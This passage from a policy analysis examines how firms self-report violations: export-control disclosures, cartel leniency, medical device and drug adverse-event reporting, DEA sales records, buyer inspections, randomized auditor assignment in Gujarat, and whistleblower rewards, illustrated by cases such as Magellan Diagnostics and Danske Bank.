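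These shares are generous for a firm with a small error, but they cover only the violations that firms chose to disclose, which may be very different from the ones they didn't. Suppose exporters commit 900 minor violations and 100 serious ones in a year, and disclose half of the minor ones and 5% of the serious ones. The agency receives 455 disclosures, only five of them about serious violations. If firms then begin to disclose every minor violation, the total almost doubles to 905, but 95 serious violations remain undisclosed.

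The penalties encourage this pattern. A firm that reports a filing error expects a warning letter at worst and gains a reputation for openness, while a firm that has supplied a blacklisted customer for years expects a large fine and the loss of the account, and may have to answer to prosecutors. The discount is therefore most dependable for the least serious violations.

Environmental enforcement provides direct evidence of what firms disclose when doing so lowers their penalties. The Environmental Protection Agency waives most of the punitive part of a fine for firms that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations disclosed under this policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically less serious and more often concerned paperwork. Firms may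 have been hiding more serious violations, or minor ones may be easier to find in their own files. Either way, the number of disclosures is a poor measure of candour.

GAO reported that voluntary disclosures accounted for 94% of the cases that the State Department's compliance office opened. That could mean that arms exporters are very honest, or that the department rarely finds violations itself. It sent firms only about 56 demands for information a year based on tips and referrals, and inspections of foreign buyers added fewer than ten potential violations a year. If exporters know that the chance of detection is this low, the standard model predicts that they will not disclose serious violations.

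BIS received more disclosures of serious violations after it began to penalize firms for not disclosing them. Its faster handling of minor cases from June 2022 had not materially changed the number of disclosures, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*. The Volkov Law Group's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations* reports 80% more disclosures of serious violations in fiscal year 2023 than in 2022. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports a 30% rise in the 12 months after some of the policy changes.

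Both figures suggest some effect, but half of fiscal year 2023 had passed before the April announcement. BIS also announced Seagate's $300 million penalty the day after it announced the new policy, so nobody can separate the policy's effect from the penalty's. And a rise in disclosures of serious violations doesn't show how many remain undisclosed.

### Why cartel members race to confess

The best evidence that leniency can expose serious wrongdoing comes from price-fixing. In August 1993 the Justice Department began to guarantee immunity to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation started. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied how many cartels the department discovered in each six-month period from 1985 to 2005.

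Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller relied on the timing of discoveries. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump soon after it begins. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because fewer cartels exist. Discoveries followed this pattern. Miller's estimates imply that the detection rate rose by roughly 60% and that the rate at which new cartels formed fell by about as much. The study rests on a single policy change, and courts were also imposing larger fines for price-fixing in the 1990s, which may explain part of the fall.

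The policy works by giving each member of a cartel a reason to confess before the others do. Suppose five companies fix prices, and each believes that any one of the other four has a 10% chance of confessing this year. The chance that at least one of those four will confess is then 34%, even without a government investigation. The first company to confess pays no criminal fine, and the others face prosecution with an insider's evidence against them. Each company therefore has more reason to confess first if it thinks the others are likely to confess.

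A single seller doesn't have to worry that another seller will report first. The customer who receives the diverted goods wants the supply to continue, and may be in a country where American prosecutors can't offer it anything useful or threaten it with much. A seller that stays silent therefore has no particular reason to expect the customer to report the diversion.

A weak form of the race can still arise. A disclosure must reach the government before the government learns of the violation elsewhere, so a manufacturer and a reseller that both know about a diversion each risk losing their discount if the other reports first. In 2023, BIS tried to strengthen the incentive to report by promising firms credit towards any future penalty if they reported someone else's violation. It also drew attention to cash awards for individual informants. According to the Volkov Law Group, tips from industry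 rose by a third in fiscal year 2023. A large diversion scheme, such as the alleged $2.5 billion trade in Super Micro servers, may involve enough people that one of them reports it.

A seller and its employees can have opposite interests in disclosure. Cartel leniency normally protects executives who confess along with their company, but in its letter to Bosch, the Justice Department (2026) expressly protected no individuals. At the Universities Space Research Association, a NASA contractor, an employee used an intermediary to hide an illegal export and then faked evidence that he had checked the buyer. The Justice Department's *In re Universities Space Research Association* records that the organisation reported him and escaped charges, while he was sentenced to 20 months in prison.

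Offering firms lower penalties for disclosure works well when a junior employee was responsible for the illegal sales. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security recognises a disclosure only if senior management has authorised it. Senior managers who approved the sales themselves would therefore have to risk prison to save the shareholders money.

### What firms do after they disclose

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether disclosure is a sign that a firm is really policing itself. They compared facilities that had disclosed violations under the EPA's policy with similar facilities that had not. Regulators later inspected the disclosers less often, but the disclosers still improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified on average.

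Some of those firms may have been planning to improve anyway and disclosed as part of that effort. The researchers matched facilities on what they could observe, which would not capture a new manager's intentions. The finding also applies only partly to diversion, because an exporter that stops illegal sales to a customer loses that revenue for good, while a factory that repairs a leaking valve keeps its customers.

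Short and Toffel's earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), is more directly useful to an export agency. It found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Leniency seems to work best on firms that already feel watched, as the standard model predicts. Extreme Networks, which came forward when the journalist called, fits this pattern.

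### Does leniency make violations cheaper?

A firm that can count on a discount may take less care, or may ship the goods first and confess later. Kaplow and Shavell's formula for the confession penalty would remove any gain from planning to confess, but an export agency can't apply it without knowing how likely it was to catch the firm. The agency can still make sure that the sale loses money even after the discount, as Bosch's penalty did. In November 2024, by contrast, BIS fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 after it disclosed $17 million of shipments to a blacklisted Chinese company. A fine of about 3% of the shipments' value may be reasonable for a clerical mistake, which was the company's explanation, but it would not deter a firm that often made such mistakes and profited from them.

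The best reply to the objection is Miller's finding that fewer cartels formed after the government offered immunity. But leniency deterred cartels by making it much more likely that someone would confess, and a lone exporter faces less of that risk. For exporters, the deterrent has to come from the penalty for silence and the government's own ability to detect violations. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations considered BIS's fines too small to compel better compliance and its budget too small for enough checks abroad. The large fines of 2025 and 2026 partly address the first complaint.

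The engineering company Exyte disclosed its violations and still paid $1.5 million, against a maximum of more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). Lawyers at Troutman warn that if the government becomes more aggressive towards firms that disclose, companies may prefer to deal with violations internally rather than report them.

Raising the penalty for silence avoids that problem but can make firms more reluctant to look, as in the earlier numerical example. BIS defines a deliberate decision not to disclose as one a firm makes after it "uncovers" a significant violation. A firm that never looked cannot have made that decision, so only firms that searched face the harsher treatment. BIS criticised Bosch for its tiny compliance team and the warnings it ignored, but it could do so because Bosch had come forward and opened its files. An exporter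 that neither searches nor discloses may never have to explain how small its team is.

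## Reports on a firm's own products: drugs and medical devices

The maker of a drug or medical device usually hears about harm whether it looks or not, because patients, doctors and hospitals complain to it, whereas an exporter that doesn't look for violations may never hear of one. The maker then has to decide whether a complaint describes something it must report, and under what heading. The FDA depends heavily on those decisions. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, its public database of device problems, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025).

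### Who decides whether the product was to blame

Under the drug rule, the company has fairly little discretion. It must report within 15 days any serious harm that the drug's label doesn't list, whatever it thinks the cause was. Other events go into periodic reports, quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that. The company's opinion about the cause matters mainly for events in post-approval studies, which need a 15-day report only if the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible. If the company fails to report, the rule in the eCFR says the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval, which would end all sales of it.

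Device makers have 30 days to report, or five working days when the public needs urgent protection. They also have more discretion, because they must report only if information "reasonably suggests" that the device may have caused harm or could do so if it malfunctioned again. They need not report if someone qualified to make a medical judgement could reasonably conclude that the device played no part. Under the regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *How do I complete and submit an individual adverse event report?*, physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers all count as qualified, and they need not be independent of the maker. The maker must keep the reasoning on file, where an inspector can read it.

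Under the definitions in the eCFR's *21 CFR Part 803*, the reporting period starts when any employee learns of a reportable event, whether that person is a repair technician or works in the safety department.

Hospitals must also tell both the FDA and the maker within ten working days if a device may have caused a death. They report a serious injury only to the maker, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device, and they don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. The FDA therefore gets an independent account of many deaths, but relies mostly on the maker for everything else.

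### Six hundred thousand late reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) measured how often manufacturers met the 30-day deadline. It covered the 4.43 million initial reports that 3,028 manufacturers filed between September 2019 and the end of 2022, and compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports on time, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, some of which implied that the FDA received the report before the manufacturer knew about the event.

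BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, put the number of late reports at over 1.2 million. This overstates the finding, because it includes about 685,000 reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, or 16% of those with usable dates.

The release also gives the figures for each type of event:

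| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Reports of deaths were late least often, which is the opposite of what would happen if makers mainly delayed their most damaging reports. However, 22.4% of the dated reports about the highest-risk class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class.

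Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%) together accounted for 54.8% of all the late reports. Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from unreported events it found when it reviewed two million service records after an FDA inspection in March 2020, not from delayed customer complaints. If so, much of the largest group of late reports exists because an inspection led the company to search its records. A manufacturer with the same unreviewed records and no inspection would have had a better score, since the study could include only reports that were eventually filed. Whatever the reason for the delay, patients used the devices before the events were reported.

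A single glucose monitor accounted for roughly 42,000 of the late reports, or 7%. Its maker filed other reports on time throughout the period but sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. The timing could mean either that the recall prompted a search of old files or that the maker held the reports back until they could no longer hurt sales.

Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths to the FDA?*, describes a study by Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic of 1.6 million reports that drug companies filed between 2004 and 2014. About 10% of the reports were late. Companies took more than 90 days to file 4% of reports that didn't involve a death and almost 6% of those that did. Karaca-Mandic told the Minnesota Daily that investigating an event can take longer than the 15 days allowed, and deaths may well take longest to investigate.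 But the FDA asks for the raw information first and accepts follow-up reports later, so an investigation is a poor excuse for a delay of several months.

### Deaths under milder headings

The FDA says it reads every device report the sender classifies as a death but lacks the staff to read most others, according to ICIJ's *Medical device-related deaths being 'miscategorized' in key US database, study finds*. A death filed as an injury or a malfunction can therefore go unread, which has almost the same effect as not filing it.

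*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) estimated how often reports of patient deaths are filed under other headings. The researchers used a language-processing program to search the written descriptions in reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired". The program flagged 290,141 reports, of which the senders had classified 52.1% as deaths. The researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 of the other flagged reports and found that the patient had died in 23% of them. At that rate, senders had filed about 31,552 deaths under other headings among the remaining reports, which numbered roughly 139,000. That is 17% of all the deaths. News coverage has often given the 23% as the share of deaths that senders misclassified, which is too high.

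The FDA objected that a report of a patient's death doesn't automatically belong under "death", since many of the disputed reports concerned high-risk devices, which doctors often use in people who are already dangerously ill. This is a fair point, because a maker that has good reason to think the illness killed the patient may use another heading. But the rule requires "death" when the cause is unknown. Senders also file reports under "death" by mistake. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes two reports about a glucose monitor that the sender had filed as deaths although, according to their text, the device was not involved.

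### Magellan's lead tests

LeadCare II, a device made by Magellan Diagnostics of Massachusetts, performed more than half of all blood lead tests in the United States from 2013 through 2017. Many of the patients were children, in whom lead can cause irreversible harm. In June 2013 the company learned that a related device, LeadCare Ultra, could give falsely low readings. It began selling the device later that year without telling customers or the FDA about the fault, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, recounts in *Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for Concealing Malfunction in Lead Testing Devices*. In August 2014 customers discovered the fault and complained. Magellan should have reported it to the FDA within 30 days but didn't do so until April 2015. The company's 2013 tests had also indicated the same fault in LeadCare II when used on blood from a vein, but it didn't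 tell the FDA until November 2016.

According to the charges in *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Charged with Conspiracy, Wire Fraud and FDA Violations*, the delay had a commercial explanation. LeadCare II brought in more revenue than any other Magellan product, and executives were preparing to sell the company. Prosecutors alleged that the chief executive, Amy Winslow, told an employee to stop studying the fault because Magellan needed "plausible deniability". Another firm bought Magellan for $66 million in March 2016, eight months before the LeadCare II report, and Winslow received a bonus of about $2 million. The three executives later pleaded guilty to fewer offences than prosecutors had charged, so the pleas don't establish all these details.

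Much of the truth came out under pressure from outsiders. According to the charges, after the customers' complaints, Magellan filed its first report only because a consultant said they would tell the FDA if it didn't. The FDA warned the public in May 2017 and inspected the company. In its warning letter, *Magellan Diagnostics, Inc* (2017), the agency said staff had logged some complaints as "support requests" and had left the section on FDA reporting blank in five complaints about low or inconsistent results. The quality director told inspectors that the company hadn't worked out how to turn a support request into a complaint in its software.

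In 2024 a court ordered Magellan to pay a $21.8 million fine, $10.9 million in forfeiture and at least $9.3 million to patients. The total, $42 million, is almost two thirds of what its former owners sold the company for eight years earlier. Winslow got a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, half a percent of the bonus, according to *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements and FDCA Violations*. An owner or manager who intends to leave soon can gain nearly as much by delaying a report as by never making one.

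### Reports the public could not see

From 1997 to 2019, the FDA kept millions of reports out of public view. Under its Alternative Summary Reporting programme, a device maker could ask to send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. The FDA granted 108 of these exemptions. Shuren, then head of its device centre, explained in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that they were meant to let staff concentrate on new risks.

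The summaries did not appear in MAUDE, the public database. In 2016 MAUDE contained 84 reports of harm from surgical staplers, while the FDA privately received almost 10,000 more reports of stapler malfunctions, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*. A surgeon who checked MAUDE would have had good reason to think the staplers were reliable. A recent FDA commissioner had not heard of the programme.

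The FDA began winding the programme down in 2017, when it required makers to publish at least the number of events behind each summary. Journalists revealed the programme's scale in March 2019, and the FDA revoked the last 13 makers' exemptions that June. It then released records of 5.7 million incidents. These included 176 deaths, although the programme's rules excluded almost all reports of deaths. About two thirds of the deaths fell under an exception for certain heart valves, but 59 did not. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* found corrections for only eight of those 59. A successor programme still accepts quarterly summaries, but only for malfunctions, and the FDA publishes them.

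The stapler makers had reported the malfunctions to the FDA. Because the public couldn't see the reports, the makers lost few sales by filing them, much as banks lose little business by filing theirs. But surgeons and researchers couldn't see the reports either, so they couldn't notice what the FDA's staff missed.

### Telling the causes of silence apart

Many events never reach the maker or the FDA because hospitals and users don't report them, so most of the gap between events and reports would remain even if manufacturers were perfectly honest. In surveys pooled by *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, about 45% of health workers had come across harm involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported any. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites an Australian estimate that about 0.5% of device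 events are officially reported.

However, weak information from users can't explain late reports, because the study by Everhart and colleagues measures delay from when the maker learns of the event. Doubt about the cause might explain a delay of a few weeks, but it much less convincingly explains delays of over six months, which make up two thirds of the late reports. A maker can file what it has and correct it later.

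Commercial motives are harder to distinguish from disorganisation. Everhart and colleagues say they could not determine why makers reported late. Every maker has a commercial interest in delay, but three submitted most of the late reports, which suggests that something particular to those firms also matters, such as their record-keeping or their size. In the Magellan case, prosecutors could allege a motive because they had evidence of what executives told their staff, which no database of reports contains.

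Unclear causation remains a serious alternative to self-interest as an explanation for misclassified deaths. When an insulin-pump user's death was found in the hidden database, the manufacturer, Medtronic, said the patient had died of a stroke and pneumonia. An outsider reading a short description usually can't tell whether such an explanation is right.

A better test is possible for some deaths because hospitals must report them to both the FDA and the maker. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* keep separate records from the hospital and the maker, so researchers could pair the two reports of each death to check whether makers consistently choose milder headings or later dates. A consistent difference would be hard to explain by missing information, since both reports describe the same patient.

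### Designing rules for a maker that judges itself

The drug rule has the better trigger, because an outsider can check whether a patient died or went to hospital and whether the label mentions the problem. The company can still give its opinion on the cause in the report, but can't use that opinion as a reason not to file one. Applying the same trigger to every device would make useful reports harder to find, as in the crying-wolf model, because many people with pacemakers die of something else and each death would require a report. Malfunctions also need their own trigger, since a test that understates a patient's lead level causes no immediately visible injury. For a testing device, the rule could specify how far two readings of the same sample may differ before the maker must report the difference.

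Counting the reporting deadline from the day any employee learns of an event prevents a company from waiting until its lawyers agree that there is a problem. But the company supplies that date, and the FDA has complained in letters to drug companies that they manipulated it. Everhart and colleagues recommend making the date compulsory on electronic reports, which would at least prevent companies from leaving it blank. The deadline rule also gives a company a reason to keep employees from learning of events, by halting a study or leaving service records unread (or, at an AI developer, the logs of what its model did). Companies should therefore also be required to review complaints and records on a schedule.

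Additional reporters make silence riskier for a firm even if each one is unreliable. Suppose ten hospitals notice the same fault and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the FDA. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. In the earlier example with $100 million of lost sales and full amnesty, raising the detection probability from 10% to 40% cuts the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile from $900 million to $150 million. But the complaints have to reach the regulator, and Magellan's customers complained to Magellan. Madris Tomes, a former FDA manager, has proposed that doctors report faulty devices directly to the FDA and send the manufacturer a copy, according to RAPS's *Study calls for proactive surveillance*. Ma made a similar suggestion for drugs, where only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports went directly to the FDA in 2013.

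Public data let outsiders find the late reports and the misclassified deaths. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single public system for adverse event reports, which it planned to extend to devices in May, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the system doesn't change what makers must submit. Honest reporting can lose a maker more sales when the reports are public, because customers may avoid a product with a long list of incidents even if the list is long only because the product is popular or its maker is candid. Everhart and colleagues suggest regularly publishing the names of the makers and devices with the most late reports. If the list ranked makers by the share of their reports that were late, a company would have to report faster, rather than less, to improve its position.

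## Checks the firm does not control: records, inspectors, auditors and employees

Becton Dickinson says it found its unreported device events after an FDA inspection, and Extreme Networks went to prosecutors only after a journalist called. In both cases an outsider made it riskier for the firm to stay silent. A government can try to create that risk deliberately by collecting sales records, inspecting buyers, sending in auditors or paying employees for information. The DEA had such records throughout the opioid crisis but made surprisingly little use of them.

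### Sales records that few people searched

A distributor decides which orders to call suspicious, but it has much less control over what the DEA's sales database contains. Manufacturers and distributors of the most tightly controlled drugs must report what they buy and sell to this database, the Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). When one wholesaler sells to another, both report the sale, so the DEA can compare the two reports. A distributor that left out its sales to a pharmacy would appear to have bought more pills than it could account for.

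The records were detailed enough to expose places like Kermit, where McKesson alone was sending the pharmacy about 24 hydrocodone pills a day for every resident. Anyone with the shipment records and census figures could have worked that out. In 2019 the Washington Post and a West Virginia newspaper company won the release of ARCOS data in court. The data showed 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, and reporters could trace them from distributor to pharmacy.

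The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) explains some of the delay. DEA analysts waited for a full year of filings before preparing packages for field offices on whom to investigate, so a pattern that emerged in 2018 would not reach investigators until 2019. ARCOS also left out as many as nine opioid compounds, including tramadol, which medical examiners had found in 949 overdose deaths in Florida.

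When GAO asked about automated analysis, DEA officials named one algorithm, which compared large drug purchases in an area with its population. That is the right calculation for finding a town like Kermit, but they ran it only once a quarter. Field offices sent the database's staff about 800 requests in 2018, and some 60% were for reports that investigators used mainly in inspections they had already scheduled. As with bank reports at the tax agency, investigators used the data more to fill in existing cases than to start new ones. The agency that runs Medicare was already using automated analysis to identify unusual prescribers.

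The DEA also could not easily compare a distributor's sales with its suspicious order reports, which would have been the simplest way to catch a firm that sold a lot and reported little. About 1,400 firms had a duty to report, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found reports from only eight of them in the DEA's central database, which one DEA manager called a "joke". After earlier violations, those eight had signed agreements to report to headquarters. The other reports went to field offices, whose staff could not find them when the inspectors asked.

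Even good analysis achieves little if the agency does not act on it. The DEA rarely used immediate suspensions from 2013 onwards, although Congress did not make them harder to impose until 2016. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2017, the agency's head took an average of 302 days to make a final decision after a judge's recommendation. Field staff had become reluctant to bring cases to the agency's lawyers, with whom they had a poor relationship.

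The probability of detection is the product of the probabilities at each step. Suppose the records would reveal 95% of diversion, the agency has a 10% chance of running the analysis that finds a given case, and it acts on half of what it finds. The probability of detection is then just under 5%. Perfect records would raise it to 5%, while doubling the amount of analysis would raise it to 9.5%.

The records helped prove violations afterwards. According to the inspector general, most major cases against manufacturers and distributors relied heavily on suspicious order reports or the lack of them. This gives a distributor some reason to worry about a case in the distant future, but doesn't prevent the shipment itself.

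The DEA has since made the data more useful to distributors. A tool it introduced in February 2018 and improved a year later shows a distributor how many others supplied a customer over the previous six months, and how much each sold. Like the clearinghouse under the opioid settlement, the tool makes it harder for a distributor to claim it didn't know what a customer was buying elsewhere. The DEA also set up a new analysis section in March 2019, but by that October it had not documented what the section would analyse.

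### Inspecting the buyer

Sales records end with the last reported sale. To learn what happened to the goods afterwards, an authority usually has to ask the buyer or go and look. The State Department has done this for American arms since 1990 through its Blue Lantern programme, which covers commercial sales that need a licence from the department. Officials in Washington ask the embassy in the buyer's country to check that the buyer exists, ordered the goods and can keep them secure. They can ask before they approve a licence or after the goods have shipped. Embassy staff may interview the buyer or visit the site. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the department marks the case unfavourable and can then refuse or revoke the licence, add the company to a watch list or refer the case for enforcement.

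In its annual reports to Congress, the department has typically recorded several hundred checks a year, against tens of thousands of licence applications, and marked roughly a fifth of the checks unfavourable. That share is not an estimate of how often American arms exports are diverted, because officials choose cases that already look risky, for example because the buyer is unfamiliar, the shipping route makes little sense or the goods are especially sensitive. Many unfavourable results are also far from proof of diversion. The buyer may have refused to cooperate, had no record of the order, or used an intermediary that the licence didn't mention.

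A small number of checks detects more diversion when the department selects them carefully. Suppose it checks 400 of 25,000 licences, or 1.6%, and a diverter is ten times as likely as the average buyer to be checked. If a check on a diverter uncovers the diversion half the time, the detection probability is 8%. In the earlier example, with $100 million of lost sales and full amnesty, the penalty for silence would still have to exceed $1.15 billion for the exporter to be better off reporting.

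There is good experimental evidence that regulators who choose their own targets often choose well. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at a random group of factories. The extra visits were assigned at random, and the factories complied only slightly better. The regulator was already visiting the plants it thought dirtiest up to ten times a year, and half of the plants less than once a year. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits the regulator chose. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

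However, a regulator can only target what it suspects. Gujarat's inspectors could often guess which factories were dirty, whereas a well-run front company looks like any other customer. A few random checks would also let the State Department estimate how often buyers who don't look risky turn out to be a problem, which it can't do from its present figures.

A Blue Lantern check before shipment also cannot detect what a buyer does later, and embassy staff generally need the buyer and its government to cooperate. GAO found in 2011 that night-vision devices in the Persian Gulf were monitored less strictly if a company had sold them directly than if the US government had. The checks may well stop some bad sales, but they uncover so few violations that an exporter hiding an old one has little reason to fear them.

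### Who pays the auditor

Governments that can't afford enough inspectors often require a company to hire an auditor, who has skills and access that officials lack. But an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in a two-year experiment, also in Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

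Under a system that followed a court ruling in the 1990s, factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the factory's air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the bill. The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the existing system, and the researchers randomly assigned the rest to a new one that made several changes:

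- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a real audit.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of the factories, soon after the auditor's visit, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeated ones.

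The researchers also repeated the auditors' measurements at factories under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% exceeded it in the repeated measurements. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as would be expected if they had invented numbers to please their clients.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people. At the end of the study, factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varied from factory to factory). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate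 report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme cases.

The changes affect different incentives for the auditor. Under random assignment, an auditor can't win a client by promising a clean report or lose one by refusing. The central fee prevents the factory from withholding payment and removes the auditor's need to save money by skipping tests. But an auditor with a guaranteed client and fee could still make up the numbers without visiting the factory, or take a bribe. The repeated measurements make that risky, and the accuracy bonus rewards careful work. Repeated measurements alone would probably have had less effect, since an honest auditor would still have struggled to find clients.

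The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It also doesn't show that the system would last, since factories and auditors might eventually learn to corrupt the people who repeat the measurements. The results persuaded Gujarat's regulator to adopt random assignment in 2015.

An inspector can check a smokestack reading by measuring again a few days later. Nobody can re-measure a past shipment, but a second reviewer can reopen its file. A regulator could draw a random sample of the orders that a drug distributor's staff had cleared, give them to reviewers whom the distributor neither chose nor paid, and compare the two sets of decisions. AmerisourceBergen's 45-second reviews would have been hard to defend against such a comparison. The sample would also have to include orders that the software never held, because otherwise a distributor could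 pass by holding fewer orders.

A hired adviser can sometimes get a company to report a problem. Magellan reported its faulty lead test because its own consultant threatened to tell the FDA. But that consultant took a commercial risk, and most companies can find one who won't take that risk.

### Paying employees to report

Employees know things that don't appear in any database, such as why a manager cleared an order or told someone to stop testing. They also have a great deal to lose by telling an outsider. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than the Securities and Exchange Commission or the companies' auditors did. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name became public, the employee reported being dismissed,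 leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities.

Offering employees money appears to make them more likely to expose fraud. A federal law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. The law applies to much of American health care because the government pays for it. In the study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, and the study could count only frauds that were discovered, but the gap is large.

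Congress extended the idea to securities in 2010. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay the informant between 10% and 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one of them. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies that already faced similar ones under state laws, for which the new law should have changed little. Relative to that second group, the newly exposed companies became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud. The estimate depends on fraud otherwise following the same trend in both groups after the financial crisis, which is plausible but hard to check.

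A reward programme needs staff and rules as well as a statute. In January 2021 Congress created a programme, run by FinCEN, to reward tips about money laundering, but set no minimum award. In December 2022 it added a 10% minimum and extended the programme to sanctions violations. Four years after the programme was created, FinCEN had not announced any payments, so an employee who risked a career by reporting would have had little reason to count on a reward.

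#### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion flowed through accounts that Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, held for foreign customers at its small branch in Estonia. Many of these customers were shell companies with links to Russia and other former Soviet states. Howard Wilkinson, who ran the bank's trading business in the Baltic countries, noticed that a British company had told the British authorities it was dormant, even though large sums were passing through its account. In December 2013 he sent managers in Copenhagen a report, and in its subject line he accused the branch of "knowingly dealing with criminals".

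Internal auditors visited the branch a few weeks later and confirmed much of what Wilkinson said. But a later investigation that Danske commissioned from the law firm Bruun & Hjejle found that the bank had not properly investigated his allegations, told its board about them, or adequately informed the authorities. Wilkinson left in 2014 under an agreement that required him to keep quiet. The bank took until 2015 to wind down most of the business, and the public learned its scale only after the Danish newspaper Berlingske began publishing its findings in 2017. In 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

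Wilkinson reported internally, as companies say they want employees to, but his report went to people who would lose by acting on it, because the branch had been extraordinarily profitable for its size. Telling an authority directly might have shortened the affair by a year or more, though Danish and Estonian supervisors had received earlier warnings about the branch and done little.

#### The conviction of a distributor's chief executive

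A government can also threaten to prosecute the person at a firm who decides not to report suspicious orders. Rochester Drug Cooperative, a New York distributor, flagged about 8,300 orders as possibly suspicious between 2012 and 2016 and reported four to the DEA. Its annual sales of oxycodone rose from 4.7 million doses to 42.2 million over those years, and the pay of its chief executive, Laurence Doud, more than doubled. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $20 million and admitted its failures. Its former compliance chief pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors. In 2022 a jury convicted Doud of conspiring to distribute drugs illegally and to defraud the DEA, and a judge later sentenced him to 27 months in prison.

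Prosecuting executives personally addresses the problem that a manager collects a bonus now while shareholders pay the fine later. For a chief executive, even a small chance of prison may outweigh a bonus. The risk of prosecution also gives a compliance officer a good reason to refuse an instruction to stay silent, and to keep a record of it. But prosecutors had to prove what Doud knew, which required insiders' testimony and took several years. An executive who arranges never to hear about suspicious orders is harder to convict. No study seems to have measured whether other distributors reported more after the verdict.

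### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

A bill in Congress would extend the SEC's approach to export controls. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025 with diverted AI chips in mind, but it covers any violation of the commercial export rules. The Senate passed it without opposition on 20 May 2026, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us, and the House then held it "at the desk" instead of sending it to a committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to another wtfvote.us page. In June the companion's sponsor, Thomas Kean, tried to attach a version to the annual defence bill. The proposal does not appear to have become law.

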